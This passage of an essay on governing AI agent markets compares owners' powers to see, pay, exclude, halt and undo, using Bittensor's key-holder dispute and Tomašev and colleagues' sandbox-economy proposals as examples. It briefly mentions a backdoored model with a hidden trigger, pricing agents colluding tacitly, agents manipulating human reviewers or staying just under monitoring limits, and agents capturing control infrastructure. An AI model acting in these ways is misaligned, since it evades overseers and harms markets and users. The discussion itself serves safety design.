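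Suppose the owner pays S's supplier 20 per batch for work that costs the supplier 10, and another firm would pay 15 for the same work. The supplier makes 10 by staying and would make 5 by leaving, so it will accept new rules that cost it up to 5 per batch. If the owner demands a safety review that costs 8, the supplier will leave unless its pay rises by at least 3. If the other firm offered 25, the supplier would leave even under the old rules.

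Work can also continue after the pay stops. Gaspar reports that in mid-April 2026, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for their miners, and some of those miners may have been working for no reward from the network. Presumably they had other income or expected some later.

Payment helps least with undoing a result. If a customer has already filed a tax return based on bad advice, the owner can withhold S's fee, but the return stays filed. Withholding pay also can't recall a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, once somebody has published them. If a Gauntlet peer had trained the model to give a hidden response to a rare phrase, the network could cut off that peer's pay and retrain its own copy, but anyone who had downloaded the old copy would still have a model with the hidden response.

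How many of the five powers an owner has depends mostly on who runs the machines:

| Power | Program economy under one owner | Owner buying from outside suppliers | Open network whose token holders set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Every prompt, bid and message | What passes through the owner's machines, plus whatever the contracts require | Public scores, stakes and payments, but not the miners' machines |
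| Change the pay | At once | When contracts allow | By a vote or by buying and selling tokens |
| Exclude | Delete the program | End the contract | Low scores, though the component can return under a new name |
| Halt | Switch off the computer | Stop the service, though suppliers can keep working for others | Stop the payments if enough holders agree, but not the machines |
| Undo | Restore a saved state, except for effects outside the system | Correct the answers and claim damages | Reverse entries in the ledger if enough holders agree, but not copies of a model |

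Economy of Minds falls in the first column, so its designers could rewind the accounts after a bankruptcy. An owner who buys from suppliers gives up some of its power to redirect, stop and correct the whole system, but can still stop its own service if it runs the last step itself. In an open network, doing any of these requires agreement among people who may want different things.

### The keys to Bittensor

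Token holders don't control Bittensor's protocol, though the network looks like the third arrangement because anyone can join and token holders influence which subnets receive new tokens. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, upgrades and other privileged operations go through three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation. Any two of the three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, can approve a change. Token holders have no vote on the chain. An earlier version of Bittensor's documentation described a senate whose majority also had to approve proposals, but the network has since removed the senate.

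Bittensor was already planning to replace this arrangement before the public dispute over it. In early 2026, Bittensor's developer pages called it a "centralized model" that had been useful for getting the network started. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported that developers had been drafting a new system for months with little community participation.

### Covenant AI's departure

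On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI ran three of the network's leading subnets and had used one to train Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, had worked at the Opentensor Foundation. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare wrote that Bittensor's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". According to Dare, co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose, without any process or consensus.

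Dare also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant. Steeves answered each of them the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets. | He has no ability to do that. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which changed emissions as any sale does. |
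| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, and later restored the ability. |
| He retired the team's infrastructure without consulting anyone. | He was not sure what this meant. |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone else. |

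The two accounts of emissions may partly describe the same events. Gaspar explains that a subnet's share of new tokens at the time depended on how much TAO investors moved into or out of it, averaged over about 87 days. A large holder could therefore lower a subnet's pay by selling, without any special access. The averaging would have made this a gradual decline, which is hard to call a suspension. Neither man's statement shows how much the sales reduced Covenant's emissions.

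Steeves said he sold because Covenant's three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. A week later, more than half of all subnets were destroying that much of their miners' pay, so that alone would not have distinguished Covenant's.

Steeves, nicknamed Const, did not respond at first to the broader charge that he controlled the network, but in June he published an essay that conceded much of it. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he wrote that he still sets the network's direction with a small group of trusted engineers. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, and that giving up control too early would lock in mediocrity. He expected to give up the keys within about eighteen months.

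Other people in the network mostly took Steeves's side or stayed neutral. Will Squires, a co-founder of Macrocosmos, said in TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* that Steeves had funded Covenant's main subnet and hired its first staff, and that Dare was not the injured party. Gaspar thinks Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. Both Squires and Gaspar have a financial interest in the network. Steeves also suggested that Covenant wanted to use its training run to raise money. This is plausible, since another AI company, Nous Research, had left earlier and raised money at a valuation of $1 billion. But Covenant could have had that motive and still be right about who controls the network.

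Covenant had power of its own. When it sold all its subnet tokens, their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once, and TAO fell 15% within two hours. The network also had no ordinary way to stop paying the team. Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that a subnet owner could abandon the work and keep collecting 18% of the subnet's emission, and that its investors could not remove the owner. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that Steeves was asked when the departed team would stop getting paid. He said the network first had to introduce a new ownership rule and reclaim the three subnets.

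### What has changed since

A rule introduced in July lets token holders take a subnet away from its owner once the subnet is a year old (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). They lock subnet tokens in support of a candidate, and the locked tokens gradually gain weight, which Bittensor calls conviction. Originally, the candidate with the most conviction took over if the subnet's total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens.

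In August, an update to the network's accounting accidentally reduced the median cost of a takeover from 2,182 TAO to 1,765. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains the correction, which went live on August 14, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)*. A single candidate now needs more than 18% of the eligible tokens, and the median cost has risen to 3,915 TAO.

Suppose a subnet has 1,000,000 eligible tokens and a challenger permanently locks 200,000. These count as about 126,000 after 43 days and 173,000 after 86, and they pass the required 180,000 after about 99 days. Everyone can see this total, and the current owner's locked tokens count in full immediately, so the owner can wait until day 98, lock slightly more than the challenger, and keep the subnet.

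On all 88 subnets old enough for a takeover in August, the current owner had the most conviction. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* had predicted that most challenges would not be worth their cost, even under the easier 10% rule. The takeover rule probably works best against owners who have stopped attending to their subnets, which was the problem it was meant to solve.

The July release also made the network divide new tokens among subnets according to the average price of each subnet's token, with a penalty for destroying miners' pay. A large holder can still reduce a subnet's income by selling its token.

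The Triumvirate's powers have changed much less. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that on-chain governance would arrive in the summer. A preview of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) gave June 24 as the date. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on August 3, still described the system as not yet deployed, and in November Bittensor's *Releases* had no entry for it.

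Under the plan, a group of up to 20 proposers can submit a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members must approve it within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Half of the reviewer seats go to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, and half to the root validators with the largest holdings, who are not tied to any one subnet. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it, and 75% can approve it immediately.

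This would give the network a limited check on the Triumvirate. The reviewers can block changes but not propose them. Nobody elects the proposers or the Triumvirate, whose members the system itself appoints and replaces. The network also pays most of the reviewers. In the tax service, this would be like letting the suppliers of R, S and C vote on whether the owner may lower their fees.

Meanwhile the keyholders keep making large changes. In June, Yuma, a company that runs one of the largest validators, opposed Root Reborn, a plan that lets validators decide which subnet tokens to buy with their backers' dividends. According to TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn’s Design*, Yuma objected that validators could favor subnets in which they had invested, or take secret payments from subnet owners. It also asked for a published roadmap, because sudden proposals forced companies to keep revising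 their plans. The network released Root Reborn in July. Later releases capped each subnet's share of a validator's basket of subnet tokens and let the network's governors freeze trading in the baskets.

### The price of being able to intervene

Steeves defends the keyholders' power as the means of repairing the network. The August takeover rule is a good example, since the keyholders corrected their own mistake within the month. Dare objected to the same power because a company building on the network had to trust whoever held it.

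This trust affects what suppliers are willing to build. Suppose R's supplier would have to spend 1,000 on an index useful only to this tax service. The owner promises 15 per batch, and running the retriever costs 5, so the supplier would recover its money after 100 batches. But if the owner is free to change the pay, it can offer 6 once the index exists. The supplier will accept, because 6 still covers the running cost, but recovering the 1,000 will then take 1,000 batches. A supplier that foresees this won't build the index.

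The owner could promise to keep the fee at 15 for 100 batches, and to pay the supplier's remaining profit if the service stops early. That protects the supplier, but halting the service after 20 batches would then cost the owner 800. To avoid that payment, the owner might let a faulty system run longer than it should.

An open network could also discard the keys that control it, as Steeves plans to do, so that nobody could abuse them. But then nobody could repair a flawed payment rule unless the participants agreed to move to a new version of the network, and those who profited from the flaw would have reason to refuse.

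Most workable arrangements lie in between. For example, a few people could have the power to halt the system immediately but only for a short time, while changes to the pay would require notice and wider agreement. Suppliers would then risk losing a few days' income instead of their whole investment. Bittensor's planned procedure does not separate these powers. A repair or a change that hurt one company could take effect almost at once if the Triumvirate and three quarters of the reviewers agreed, or take up to nine days if they were slow or divided.

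### Sandboxes for agents

A network of agents from many firms may have no owner to hold these powers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the markets in which such agents trade a sandbox economy. It is permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. It is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it arose as people adopted agents.

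A tax service that works only on invented customers is nearly impermeable. Its mistakes harm nobody, but it also earns nothing, so a useful sandbox has to let something through. Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy by default. They warn of a crash like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, but with damage that could spread well beyond one market.

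They call permeability the critical design choice but say no single party controls it. A bank could keep its own agents out of the open market, yet its customers and trading partners might connect theirs anyway. Sealing off the whole economy would require many firms to jointly give up profitable connections.

One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If prices inside the sandbox collapsed, the authorities could suspend the exchange and contain some of the loss. Suspending it would not stop an agent from leaking customer records, which do not pass through the exchange.

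### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do. The patchwork hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. No single developer would have built the whole network, and there might be no clear moment when it became generally capable. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system from one developer, who can test it before release.

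They give two reasons to expect this: individual agents have uneven abilities, and a cheap specialist is often better value than an expensive general model. The first reason has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete software tasks that take a person under three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second reason still holds wherever specialists cost less.

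The safeguards come in four layers: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Each layer is meant to catch what another misses, but this works only if their failures are largely independent. An attacker who corrupted the identity records that every layer relies on could disable all four at once.

Many of the proposals correspond to one of the five powers:

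| Power | Proposals | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| See | Tamper-proof logs and tools for tracing a failure back to its cause | Bittensor publishes its scores and payments, which still left Dare and Steeves disagreeing about what had happened |
| Change the pay | Rewards for following safety rules, and charges for harming others | Published penalties sharply reduced collusion in simulated markets |
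| Exclude | Credentials that others can check, and deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit | Numerai's forfeitable stakes did not stop some harmful participants from making money |
| Halt | Circuit breakers, from slowing down one agent to pausing the whole market | Stock exchanges use them, but agents can act much faster than human traders |
| Undo | Legal liability and insurance | Common among human firms, though they compensate for harm and do not reverse it |

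The system could charge for harm by making agents that share a database pay a fee for each entry they add. The fee would be higher for an entry that mostly repeats existing material, because such entries make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. In the tax service, this would discourage R from flooding S with near-copies of the same document.

If R has passed part of a search to another company's agent, which has hired a third, switching off R leaves the other two running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task so that a halt reaches all of them. They also want a safe way to restart after a false alarm.

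In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, so that richer users can't simply outbid the rest. They cite an early proof of concept from 2024 in which such auctions could produce good results if the agents considered how a concession now would affect them later. Researchers have tried some of these measures, mostly in simulations, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many still have to be developed in practice.

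### Objections to a governed market

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe the transactions between agents, whereas a single model's reasoning is hard to inspect. But the transactions don't reveal everything. The pricing agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, so there was no agreement for a regulator to find. A regulator could still observe the high prices and act on them, as with the published penalties.

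People may also be too slow to supervise the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents could overwhelm human reviewers with requests or manipulate them, so they assign much of the monitoring to other AI systems, which also need supervision. Simple automatic limits reduce the problem. For example, a rule that pauses any agent making more than 1,000 trades a minute doesn't require judging the agent's intentions. But an agent that knows the limit can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them.

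Secret triggers make it harder for suppliers to trust the people in charge. If an operator pauses a company's agents and won't say why, the company can't tell whether it broke a rule or annoyed the operator. The operator could publish an encrypted copy of each rule in advance and release the key after the rule has changed. Bittensor's validators do something similar with their scores. Suppliers could then check past decisions without learning the current limits.

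Safety checks also cost money. Suppose a supplier makes 10 per batch in an unregulated market and 7 in a regulated one, where it pays 3 for testing and monitoring. It will stay in the regulated market only if customers there pay at least 3 more. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay this premium for safety certificates, and suggest that the law could forbid transactions with unregistered agents. Either would help, but the only country to enforce such a law might lose suppliers to its neighbors, so the researchers also call for international standards.

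Identifying agents, freezing their deposits and halting their trades requires central infrastructure. The most serious objection is that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture this infrastructure and use it against everyone else, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. They ask for governors who are "accountable and incorruptible" but don't say how to find them. Dividing the powers among several bodies would make capture harder, provided the bodies don't all depend on the same people. The Triumvirate's three keys don't meet this condition because they all depend on one foundation.
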